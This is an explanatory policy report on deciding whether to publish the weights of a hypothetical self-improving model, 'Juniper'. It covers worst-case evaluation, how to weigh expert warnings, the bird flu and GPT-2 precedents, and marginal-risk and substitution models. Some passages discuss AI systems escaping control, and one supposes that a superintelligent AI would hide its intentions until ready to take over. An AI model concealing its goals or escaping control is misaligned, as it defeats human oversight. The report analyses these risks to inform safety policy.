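A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can reasonably test the version it offers to customers. If it publishes the weights, people will use altered versions that the developer never tested, and they may let the model work for much longer than the tests did.

Letting a model work longer can change its test result considerably, even if its weights stay the same. When researchers in the Lyptus study raised the amount of text that GPT-5.3 Codex could process per task from two million tokens to ten million, the length of hacking task it could manage rose from 3.1 hours of human work to 10.5. A test with the smaller budget would have underestimated the model by a factor of more than three.

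Safeguards matter less for self-improvement risk than for biology or hacking. Models do not normally refuse to write training code, so a user has little to remove. It matters more how much better at research a user could make the model. Someone might train Juniper on long research projects that its developer had left out of its training, and connect hundreds of copies to divide up the work.

The risk depends on who is using the model. Zhang proposes that, before testing, developers describe the people they are worried about, including their skills, money, organisation and available time. His proposal concerns weapons and cyberattacks, but it fits self-improvement at least as well. A test in which two engineers fine-tune the model for a weekend would be weak evidence of what a well-equipped company or government could do with it.

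OpenAI made the best-known attempt at a worst-case test before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. Eric Wallace and colleagues at the company fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in two dangerous fields, biology and hacking. They trained it by trial and error on tasks related to creating biological threats, letting it browse the web, and they trained it to solve security puzzles in a programming environment. They then compared its results with those of o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" threshold in both fields.

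The fine-tuned model did worse than o3 overall, but Zhang notes that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below o3 on a test of practical know-how and troubleshooting in biology. DeepSeek's and Moonshot's open models of the time did about as well. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing the model might slightly increase the biological ability available in open models but would not advance it substantially. This finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

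The worst-case study did not cover self-improvement. OpenAI tested the ordinary version of gpt-oss-120b for this risk and found it to be below the "High" threshold, but did not report fine-tuning the model to be as good as possible at AI research. That omission probably mattered little for a model of that strength, but the same omission for a model like Juniper would leave the version people are worried about, the one fine-tuned for AI research, untested.

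To find out how good Juniper could become at AI research, the developer would have to train it to be as good as possible. This is expensive and close to the activity that the test is meant to guard against, a difficulty that does not arise in the same way with hacking. The developer could at least do the work under tight security and never publish the result. It might also prefer to keep the method secret for its commercial value, but then outsiders could not judge how hard it had tried.

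Few developers seem to do worst-case testing of any kind. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), from the American research institute RAND, proposes four evaluation practices for models that anyone can alter and reviews 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four criteria and most met none. The criteria are the reviewers' own and were not an industry standard when most of these models came out, so a family that fell short is not necessarily dangerous. Still, the result shows that evaluation practice was designed largely for closed models. A regulator who asked for existing test reports would usually get results for a version of the model that users are free to change.

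### What would a good or bad result mean?

Suppose testers give Juniper ten chances to carry out a research project from beginning to end, and it fails every time. This result is only partly reassuring, because a model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts will fail ten in a row about 90% of the time. If the attempts are independent, someone who ran 500 copies of such a model would have about a 99.3% chance (1 − 0.99^500) of at least one success. In research, one success may be enough if the person can recognise it.

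More attempts reduce this problem, and better tools and fine-tuning reduce others. But a negative result still shows only that the testers could not get the model to do the task with the money and time they had. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". That is too pessimistic about weak models, because nobody needs to worry that a model will run a laboratory if it can't finish an afternoon's programming even after a serious attempt to improve it. Krueger's point becomes important as models approach the threshold, which is also when the decision about release is difficult.

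A bad result is more informative. If Juniper does a month of a research team's work in a day in a test, it has that ability, and anyone with enough chips could use it after release. Publication might still add little risk if a similar model were already available for download. The result also wouldn't show that research would keep accelerating. An early-warning threshold should be crossed before there is serious danger, as METR thinks may have happened at Anthropic in July.

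Some of the best evidence about a model comes from its use after release. When METR reviewed Anthropic's case that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, it said the company's own evidence would not have convinced it. METR accepted the conclusion anyway, partly because the model had by then been available for some time without any public reports of it automating a key field of research. Anthropic could have withdrawn Opus 4.6 if such reports had appeared. A developer can collect the same kind of evidence before publishing a model's weights only if it hosts the model first and waits.

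## Whose warnings should count, and how much?

No test can show that a strong model is safe to publish, so officials have to rely partly on how experts interpret the evidence. Experts disagree widely about self-improvement, and most of their public warnings are not about publishing a particular model.

### What experts currently warn of

In September 2026, 22 researchers warned that automating AI research could set off an "intelligence explosion", in which years of progress take months or less. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) warns that people could lose control of AI systems, or that whoever owned the best ones could escape the usual checks on power. It describes the evidence as preliminary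 and mixed.

The same month, Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at Anthropic, resigned and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, publicly agreed with him. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. In October, Bengio called the pace towards recursive self-improvement "relentless" and wrote that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable (*If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, 2026).

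Surveys show that such worries are common among researchers. The research group AI Impacts, which ran the largest survey, asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10% in December 2024, up from 5% a year earlier, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). In a smaller survey of 103 researchers in October 2026, 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33.3% found it somewhat plausible, and only 7.8% ruled it out, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

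These numbers depend heavily on the question and on who answers it. AI Impacts also asked researchers when machines would outperform people at every task, and their answers gave a 50% chance of this by 2042. When the question was about machines being able to take over every occupation, the year was 2098. Only a tenth of the people invited replied, and staff of the leading companies were probably under-represented. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put nearly the same extinction question to people attending a talk at Harvard, and their median answer was about 50%.

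Forecasters on a standing panel are much less alarmed. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 if progress is rapid, and 1% if it is slow. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of the predictions of AI company heads.

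Some experts doubt that AI self-improvement would keep accelerating. Klainerman (2026) accepts in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* that programs can already improve their own code, but points out that this does not demonstrate a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, conducted in 2025. Twenty of them considered automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers.

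### Warning about AI and warning about a release

These warnings could all be right without giving anyone a reason to withhold a particular model. In a follow-up quoted by Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026), Hubinger himself said that the risk from present models was low but that he was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement. Bengio addressed his letter to people inside the leading companies and wrote about the race between them.

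Chan and colleagues propose company reporting, outside audits and more oversight of data centres, but no limit on publishing weights. They want developers to test some automated researchers on isolated networks so that the weights cannot get out, and presumably would not want those weights published. But they think the spread of AI capabilities could help preserve checks on power. Many of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed feared progress "accelerating behind closed doors", and publication would reduce that danger.

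The October survey is no clearer on this point. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 37.9% of the researchers chose malicious use as the main danger of the next ten years, more than chose any other danger. Open weights make malicious use easier, but the warning condition is about self-improvement.

To meet that condition, an expert who holds the general worry must also claim that this model could do the dangerous research and that publishing the model would make such research more likely than it already is. Nobody seems to have publicly made both claims about a model whose weights were about to be released. Experts did warn against specific publications in two earlier disputes, one over bird flu and one over a language model.

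### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two laboratories funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research. H5N1 rarely infected people but had killed more than half of the roughly 600 patients known by then. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam introduced a few mutations and then passed the virus from ferret to ferret until it became airborne. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group in Wisconsin combined a mutated H5N1 surface protein with genes from the 2009 pandemic virus. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*.

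The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a committee of outside experts, to review both papers. In December the board unanimously advised the journals to publish the general findings but leave out the details needed to reproduce the work. It based this advice on the manuscripts and the apparent deadliness of the virus, without evidence that anyone planned an attack. The board did not routinely object to publication, and in 2005 it had supported publishing research on the reconstructed 1918 pandemic virus. Its advice was not binding, but the journals held the papers back while officials looked for a way to give the details only to scientists who needed them.

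They did not find a workable one. In February 2012 a World Health Organization meeting, attended largely by flu specialists, favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. They thought the results would help countries recognise dangerous strains. In late March the US board met again to consider revised manuscripts, question the scientists and hear a classified briefing. Fouchier's revised paper made clear that ferrets which caught the virus through the air had not died of it. The board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. One member, Michael Osterholm, complained to the NIH that the meeting's agenda and speakers had been chosen to produce that result.

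*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. Nobody seems to have used either paper to cause harm. That is only weak evidence that the first advice was wrong, because even a 1% risk of disaster would have led to no disaster 99 times out of 100. The fact about the ferrets was a good reason to be less afraid of the virus, but the lack of a system for sharing the details was only a reason to doubt the remedy.

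The government later shifted its concern from the papers to the experiments. In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, it paused new funding for this kind of research.

### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights that could write several plausible paragraphs from a short prompt. The company itself warned that people might use the model to produce misleading news stories, impersonate others online, and automate spam and abuse. Its evidence was mainly the quality of the text. It had not shown that using GPT-2 for any of these purposes was cheaper or more effective than hiring a writer, and it admitted that it was not sure it was right to withhold the full model.

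OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model, its training data and its training code, and published a version less than a tenth of the size. Many researchers objected that they could not check the results, and some suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and gave the full model to a few outside groups for study. One group, at Cornell University, found that readers rated the full model's news stories 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.72 for the version half its size. In August, two recent graduates of Brown University published their own copy of GPT-2, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing.

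OpenAI published the full model on 5 November and said it had found no strong evidence of misuse so far. The misuse it had described came later, with better models. In 2024 the company reported that several covert propaganda campaigns had used its hosted models, apparently without reaching many people.

OpenAI was right about where the technology was going but probably wrong about GPT-2. The staged release was still useful because it gave outsiders nine months to measure what the company had only guessed at. It also inconvenienced few people, since few had a use for GPT-2 in 2019. The Brown graduates' copy shows how quickly such a delay can stop being useful when a model is inexpensive to reproduce.

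### How far a warning should move an estimate

Suppose one in a thousand models like Juniper would lead to dangerous self-improvement if published, and experts warn about 80% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones. Out of 100,000 such models, 100 are dangerous, and experts warn about 80 of them. They also warn about 9,990 of the 99,900 safe ones. A model that draws a warning therefore has about a 0.8% chance of being dangerous (80 in 10,070), up from 0.1% before the warning.

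The general rule, Bayes' theorem, is simplest with odds:

odds after the warning = odds before × (chance of a warning if dangerous ÷ chance of a warning if safe)

Here the odds of danger before the warning are 1 to 999 and the ratio is 80% ÷ 10% = 8, so the odds after the warning are 8 to 999. More than 99% of such warnings would still be false alarms. Whether that justifies a restriction depends on the size of the harm and of the benefits.

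The ratio matters much more than how alarmed the expert sounds. All the rates in the table below are invented for illustration, and the starting risk is always 0.1%.

| What the decision-maker learns | Chance of this if the model is dangerous | Chance of this if it is safe | Resulting risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| An independent expert warns | 80% | 10% | 0.8% |
| Someone who warns about every model warns | 100% | 100% | 0.1% |
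| A competitor who would gain from a restriction warns | 80% | 40% | 0.2% |
| An employee who could lose their job by warning does so | 30% | 2% | 1.5% |
| That employee says nothing | 70% | 98% | 0.07% |
| An independent expert tests the model and does not warn | 20% | 90% | 0.02% |
| Two experts warn independently | 64% | 1% | 6.0% |

If someone would have given the same warning about any model, officials learn nothing about this one from it. General warnings can still affect the risk officials assume before considering a particular model. If the arguments of Chan and colleagues persuaded an official that the risk from models like Juniper was 2% rather than 0.1%, one independent warning about Juniper would then raise it to about 14%.

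Nobody knows the real rates. The bird flu and GPT-2 cases can't supply them, because neither publication led to a disaster and a fair count would have to include all the publications that nobody warned about. The calculation is still useful for comparing warnings, even if its percentages are rough.

### Shared sources and interests

The last row of the table assumes that the two experts reach their conclusions separately. Suppose instead that half the time the second expert adopts the first one's view. Once the first has warned, the second will warn in 90% of the dangerous cases (½ + ½ × 80%) and 55% of the safe ones (½ + ½ × 10%). The second warning then multiplies the odds by only 1.6 instead of 8, and the risk is 1.3% instead of 6%.

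Warnings about self-improvement overlap in this way. The 22 researchers signed one paper, and much of their argument depends on a few studies. The economist Parker Whitfill, for example, co-wrote three of them, on the returns to research effort, on whether a shortage of compute would stop an intelligence explosion, and on how close the self-improvement loop is to sustaining itself. The figures for how much research AI already does come largely from Anthropic and OpenAI. This overlap is not a fault in the studies, but it makes the 22 signatures much weaker evidence than 22 separate investigations would be. Field and colleagues also report that people with similar employers tended to think alike.

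Financial interests and concern for reputation can bias what experts say in either direction. Sceptics among the interviewees said companies exaggerate what AI can do to impress investors. Academics, however, risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot" if they talk about an intelligence explosion. When Hubinger spoke, Anthropic was preparing a share offering that could value it at almost $2 trillion. It is hard to see why a company would want its staff to tell potential investors that its product might kill them. Brad Gerstner, whose firm has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI, dismissed the fears as nonsense, according to Dnes.bg's *От страх до пълни глупости... ИИ може да ни заличи*, a summary of a Business Insider article.

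The same article gives a reason not to treat staff warnings as purely against the staff's own interests. Companies recruit idealistic researchers by telling them that the technology is dangerous and that they can help save the world, and people who accept that offer may be inclined towards apocalyptic forecasts. Bengio writes that for years he believed what he needed to believe to continue his work. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to the non-profit laboratory he now runs, which develops AI meant to be safe by design, so he too has something to gain if people take the danger seriously.

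Excluding every expert with an interest would leave hardly anybody who understands the models, so it is more practical to ask whether that interest favors the particular warning. An Anthropic employee who warns about Anthropic's models is probably speaking against the company's commercial interest. If the same employee warned against publishing a Chinese competitor's weights, Anthropic would gain from a restriction, so officials should want stronger evidence before acting.

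### Better ways of asking experts

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method for weighting experts by how well they answer questions with known answers. Engineers and scientists have used it for subjects such as nuclear safety and volcanic eruptions. For each quantity, experts give three numbers, which they think the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. Some questions are tests whose answers the organisers already know or will soon learn.

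With 20 test questions, a perfectly calibrated expert would expect one true value below the lowest number, nine in each of the two middle ranges and one above the highest. Cooke's score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. In symbols, if *s* stands for the observed shares in the four ranges and *p* for the expected shares (5%, 45%, 45% and 5%), the organisers calculate

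2*N* × Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*), where *N* is the number of test questions,

and look the result up in a standard statistical table (chi-squared with three degrees of freedom). An expert whose true values fall 2, 8, 9 and 1 scores about 0.83. An overconfident expert whose values fall 5, 5, 5 and 5, so that half the answers lie outside the stated ranges, scores about 0.00014. The organisers multiply this score by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are, since anyone can be right by giving enormous ones, and use the product as the expert's weight. They can give no weight at all to people below a cut-off.

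For Juniper, the test questions could be about results that testers will have within weeks, such as how many research tasks the model completes after a week of fine-tuning. Such questions would reveal real weaknesses in experts' forecasts. In late 2025 the median expert on the standing panel predicted that the best AI system would solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. That was only five of 15 problems, but the institute had found the same underestimation on three earlier benchmarks.

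Credentials are a poor substitute for such a record. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts that 169 participants made in 2022 on 38 questions that had since been settled. Specialists did about as well overall as superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record of prediction, so a panel on Juniper should probably include both. But skill at predicting test scores may not carry over to an event that has never happened. Gold (2026) objects to Hubinger's 10% on similar grounds in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, arguing that no field has a record of predicting extinction by AI. That is a good reason not to treat the figure as a measurement. But officials who refuse to use numbers will still have to decide, and they will find it harder to see where two experts disagree.

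Another advantage of a standing panel is that its organisers choose the members before anyone knows which model they will be asked about, so neither the developer nor its opponents can pick them. The members also answer when they see no danger. Over time, their answers would show how often the panel raises false alarms, which is a necessary input to the update calculation.

Discussion between experts can also help, but it does not guarantee a reliable answer. In a Delphi study, experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put 272 experts through three rounds. They judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The median expert on the standing panel gave only a 62% chance that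 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The two results are hard to reconcile unless most of the 18 risks describe the same few disasters or the two groups of experts think very differently.

Published dissents would help officials see such differences. The bird flu board's 12 to 6 vote was more informative than a statement that the board supported publication. It would have been more useful if each side had also said which facts they disagreed about.

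### When it is safe to wait for visible harm

Even a well-founded warning may not require immediate action. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, observes that the public resents paying to prevent a disaster, then demands drastic measures as soon as a small one happens. He concludes that people worried about a danger should save their influence for cases where waiting for the "first foreshock" would be too late.

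He thinks that criminal hacking with open-weight models fails this test. The damage might run to billions of dollars, but governments would step in long before the internet collapsed. Bioterrorism frightens him more, but he expects AI to make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, and a first attack with two victims would be enough to bring a ban. He concedes that attacks are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that a small attack might not come before a large one.

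A takeover by a superintelligent AI passes the test, because a system clever enough to succeed would hide its intentions until it was ready, and research on controlling it could take years. Alexander wants action on such a danger in advance.

Self-improvement with published weights falls between these cases. A secret project might go unnoticed until it succeeded. But the leading companies would probably encounter the danger first, and officials could then hold back the next open model.

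That plan depends on the companies reporting what they see and on officials acting within a few months. It also does nothing about weights that are already public. Waiting is reasonable while the best open models are clearly too weak to run a research project, but much less reasonable once they are close to being able to run one.

Alexander opposed OpenAI's original plan to be open, which OpenAI announced before researchers understood how much computing power AI would need. At the time, he assumed that anyone with the algorithms could become a leading laboratory. He is less worried now that people can use a published model "but not improve upon it". A model that could do most of the improving itself would revive his original worry, at least about people with enough chips.

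### What a warning should contain

For a warning to be useful to officials, the expert should explain who would do what with the weights, and why they could not do it already. The expert should give evidence about the model itself, such as test results after a serious attempt at fine-tuning, and estimate the probability of the harm over a stated period, with and without publication. They should also say what finding would change their mind and disclose any interest in the outcome.

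In such a warning about Juniper, an expert might write that a company with 20,000 chips, now a year behind the leaders, could use the model to run most of its research. The expert would report that after two weeks of fine-tuning, Juniper completed 11 of 20 month-long research projects, while the best model already available for download completed two. The expert would also estimate that publishing Juniper would raise the chance of a dangerous, unsupervised successor within two years from 0.2% to 1%. The expert would withdraw the warning if another developer published an equally good model, or if a trial with 20,000 chips showed that Juniper made little difference.

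Other experts could dispute every part of this, which is its main advantage over a bare statement that AI might kill everyone. Hubinger gave a probability but was not writing about a release. The bird flu board described a mechanism and had evidence about the virus, but gave no probability. Fouchier's clarification about the ferrets could count against the board's warning because the board had said what it was afraid of. If experts do not say what would change their minds, officials who restrict a model on their advice will not know when to lift the restriction.

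## How can the benefits and the added risk be weighed?

In the imagined warning about Juniper, the expert put the chance of a dangerous successor within two years at 0.2% if the model's weights are not published and 1% if they are. Officials deciding whether to release the weights can affect only the difference of 0.8 percentage points, so that is the added risk to compare with what people would gain from the release.

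### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of a release is the difference between the risk with it and the risk without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) put this idea at the centre of the debate about open weights and applied it to deliberate misuse. For example, a model that recites facts about a virus adds little risk if Wikipedia has the same facts.

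Kapoor and colleagues' method has six steps. An analyst describes the threat and the people behind it, estimates the risk that would exist without open models, and lists the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, assesses how easily people could defend against the added risk, and states the remaining assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six.

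They also applied the method to two dangers and got opposite results. In early 2024, open models added little to the danger of automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for finding flaws and defenders could use the models too. Open models added a lot to the danger of fake sexual images, because people could fine-tune an image model to depict a particular person. The first result is out of date now that open models can write exploits, so an estimate of marginal risk needs to include its date.

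Kapoor and colleagues did not offer the method as a complete basis for release decisions. It includes no way to weigh benefits against risk, and it leaves out what is lost by not releasing a model. They also excluded AI takeover, which they considered speculative.

Marginal risk may not suit such dangers anyway. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends it for dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, but not for those that AI creates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) correctly adds that loss of control has no baseline in a world without language models. But the baseline for a decision about one release is the world in which Juniper stays on its developer's servers and everyone else's models exist. The expert's 0.2% applies to that world.

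*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* also advises stating the increase in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks. It would be correct to say that Juniper's release makes the danger "five times as likely" or "0.8 percentage points more likely", but only the second figure can be weighed against a benefit.

### How small increases add up

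If officials compare each new model with the best one already available, every release lowers the standard for the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small, individually acceptable increases in risk can compound into a large total. Suppose officials allow any release that adds no more than a 0.5% chance of catastrophe, and twenty models pass, each at that limit. If the chances are independent, the total is 1 − 0.995^20, or about 9.5%, which officials would presumably have refused if asked to accept it all at once.

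The blog post *marginal risk is bs* points out that a developer can also pass such a test by adding the same total risk in smaller steps. If ten companies each add 1% in a month, the total rises by 10%. The post originally assumed that the risk one developer adds is roughly the total divided by the number of developers, but a reader showed that it can be much smaller. In the reader's example, each of three developers has an 80% chance of building a superintelligent AI, and the first one built has a 10% chance of being safe. The chance of disaster is 86.4% with two developers and 89.3% with three, so the third adds less than three percentage points.

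The reader's arithmetic is right, and the post's author accepted it, but it hardly supports judging developers by marginal risk. The third developer adds so little risk only because the other two have already made disaster very likely.

How much risk a second model adds depends on the danger. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) considers a terrorist who wants help with a biological weapon. A second model of equal ability adds little risk if the terrorist knows about the first, can easily switch to it, and gains nothing from using both. With loss of control, the risks do add up. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping control, there is nearly a 2% chance that at least one of two such models will escape.

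How much a new open-weight model adds to the risk of self-improvement depends on how the improvement would happen. A well-equipped company that already uses one published model as its automated researcher gains little from another that is equally good. But if the danger is that an altered copy starts to pursue its own improvement, every new model is another chance for this to happen.

Companies already make such comparisons in their own safety frameworks. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published frameworks in October 2025 referred to risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's framework allowed it to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, as long as doing so did not meaningfully raise the overall risk and OpenAI remained more protective than the competitor. Williams and colleagues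 find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls comparing one open-weight release with the previous one "bad risk management policy". In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen (2025) ask developers to at least disclose whether their baseline is the technology of about 2023 or the most dangerous models now available.

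Officials need the comparison with current models to see what a restriction would achieve, and the comparison with 2023 to see how far the total risk has risen. If the risk were already three points above its 2023 level and Juniper would add 0.8, stopping Juniper would prevent about a fifth of the combined increase. That might be worth doing, but most of the increase would remain.

Some older industries limit total risk instead. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), the British nuclear industry treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Nobody can estimate the risk from AI well enough to enforce a limit like that. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) propose a weaker measure, in which developers periodically review whether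 the growth in capability across many releases has changed the right threshold for the next one.

Concordia AI and Z.ai developed that framework together, and it leaves out loss of control. They saw no substantial evidence that open release makes loss of control worse than closed release does. Casper and colleagues also think it is unclear how much risk open models add compared with closed ones. Both views are fair given experience so far, but that experience comes from models that were probably too weak to run a research project, so it is weak evidence about a model that can run one.

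### Whom does withholding delay?

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, puts benefits and risks into one calculation. It deals with AI models that help both attackers and defenders, and most of its examples come from computer security. A developer has finished such a model and chooses between four policies:

- Controlled access: people use the model through the developer's servers or with its approval.
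- A defender-first window: selected defenders get an early copy, and the public gets the weights later.
- Immediate open weights with default safeguards, which skilled users can remove.
- Immediate open weights with minimal restrictions.

The decision to release or withhold a model affects three groups. If the developer withholds it, sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can look for a substitute. They might steal the weights, train a copy on the model's answers, buy access through an intermediary or use a comparable foreign release. Opportunistic adversaries have few such options, and there are more of them when public access is easy. Defenders, the many organisations and software maintainers who would use the model for protection, may also find a substitute, but often more slowly.

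Commey assumes that when a sophisticated adversary or a defender lacks a substitute, their chance of finding one in the next week stays the same however long they have searched. The rate is λ per year, so the average wait is 1/λ years.

If *t* years are divided into *n* short intervals, the chance that a group finds a substitute in any one interval is about λ*t*/*n*, so the chance that it still has none after *t* years is about (1 − λ*t*/*n*)^*n*. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches e^(−λ*t*), where e is about 2.718.

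Now let *q* be the useful capability that the model gives the group. If the developer withholds the model, the group has a substitute at time *t* with probability 1 − e^(−λ*t*), so its expected capability is *q*(1 − e^(−λ*t*)). If the developer publishes, the group has *q*. Publication therefore adds

*q* − *q*(1 − e^(−λ*t*)) = *q*e^(−λ*t*)

In the paper's baseline, λ is 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries, an average wait of about 13 months, and 0.70 for defenders, an average wait of about 17 months. For opportunistic attackers, λ is close to zero. If *q* is the same for everyone, publication adds the following amounts.

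| Time after release | Sophisticated adversaries | Defenders | Opportunistic attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.79*q* | 0.84*q* | Nearly *q* |
| 1 year | 0.39*q* | 0.50*q* | Nearly *q* |
| 2 years | 0.15*q* | 0.25*q* | Nearly *q* |

Defenders gain more from open weights than sophisticated adversaries do, because withholding the weights would have delayed defenders longer. This is the strongest part of the case for openness, and it contradicts the common assumption that a restriction mainly holds back the people it is aimed at.

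It doesn't show that release is better, because opportunistic attackers gain the most. If attackers did as much harm with each unit of capability as defenders did good, the figures for one year would give 0.50*q* of good and 1.39*q* of harm, before counting any irreversible loss. Opportunistic attackers may do much less harm with each unit, and publication also has commercial and scientific benefits, but someone has to estimate all of this before the comparison is meaningful.

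The result also depends on the model being equally useful to adversaries and defenders. In Commey's own baseline, it is worth 1.10 units to sophisticated adversaries and 0.95 to defenders, so adversaries gain more from publication for the first seven months and defenders gain more after that. Adversaries also do not always find substitutes faster than defenders. In one of Commey's counterexamples, adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at a rate of 1.5, and after a year publication has added 0.82*q* to the adversaries and only 0.22*q* to the defenders.

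### How the best policy changes

To rank the four policies, Commey adds up the benefits and harms of each over time, counting later ones for less, and subtracts an expected one-time loss. For open weights, that loss reflects that released weights can't be recalled. With the baseline values, a defender-first window of 1.72 years ranks slightly ahead of immediate release with safeguards, followed by controlled access and then release with minimal restrictions. Commey warns against taking the 1.72 years as a recommendation, since the calculation allowed no more than two years.

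He then tried 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs. Release with safeguards was the best policy in 43.6% of them, the defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimal restrictions in 6.8%. The best policy varied with the inputs mostly as one would expect.

| Input | Controlled access is best when the input is in its lowest quarter | Controlled access is best when it is in its highest quarter |
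|---|---|---|
| Harm from opportunistic misuse | 2.5% of cases | 38.2% |
| Speed at which adversaries find substitutes, relative to defenders | 25.3% | 12.9% |
| Benefits of wider access | 31.5% | 6.5% |
| Chance of a serious failure of the controlled system itself | 25.8% | 12.7% |

The amount of casual misuse and the benefits of access matter more than how fast adversaries find substitutes. Release with safeguards also does much better if many independent defenders produce protection that a few selected ones could not. It comes out ahead in 26.8% of cases when that effect is weakest and in 60.4% when it is strongest.

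These percentages are shares of the combinations Commey chose, not probabilities that a policy is right. They change a lot with his choices. Controlled access wins in 7.7% of cases if he narrows the ranges of the inputs and in 32.3% if he widens them. He also lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including how long sophisticated adversaries need to find a substitute. Officials therefore can't use the calculation to decide what to do about the next Kimi, but they can use it to identify which claims to check when a developer argues that adversaries would get the model anyway.

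In a simplified version, Commey proves that faster substitution by adversaries always makes release more attractive relative to control. Release is often the better choice above a certain speed of substitution, but if the irreversible loss is large enough, control is better at any speed.

### Extending the calculation to self-improvement

Commey did not apply his model to self-improvement, so what follows is an extension. The sophisticated adversaries become companies and governments with enough chips to run an automated laboratory, whether or not they mean harm. Opportunistic attackers almost disappear, because people with few chips can do little AI research. Defenders also gain less, because they have no patch to install against a dangerous successor.

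Holding back Juniper achieves far more if other developers hold back too, because publication then saves the well-equipped groups more time. If another developer publishes an equally good model after four months on average, λ is 3, and Juniper's release adds only 0.05*q* after a year. If every developer held back and a group needed two years on average to build its own, λ would be 0.5 and the release would add 0.61*q*.

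The irreversible loss now dominates the calculation. Write it as *pL*, where *L* is the size of the loss and *p* is the probability that publication adds. Let *B* be the net benefit of publishing, after subtracting ordinary misuse. Publishing is worthwhile if *B* is greater than *pL*, so the break-even probability is

*p* = *B*/*L*

The two cases below use invented numbers. In the first, a system somebody built with Juniper disrupts computer networks around the world until people shut it down. In the second, it kills all eight billion people, and the calculation counts each life at $1 million. The benefit is smaller in the second case because most users have a good alternative to the weights.

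| | Worldwide disruption | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Net benefit of publishing, *B* | $20 billion | $2 billion |
| Loss, *L* | $1 trillion | $8,000 trillion |
| Break-even probability, *B*/*L* | 2% | 1 in 4 million |
| Expected loss if *p* is 0.8% | $8 billion | $64 trillion |
| Result if *p* is 0.8% | Publish | Withhold |

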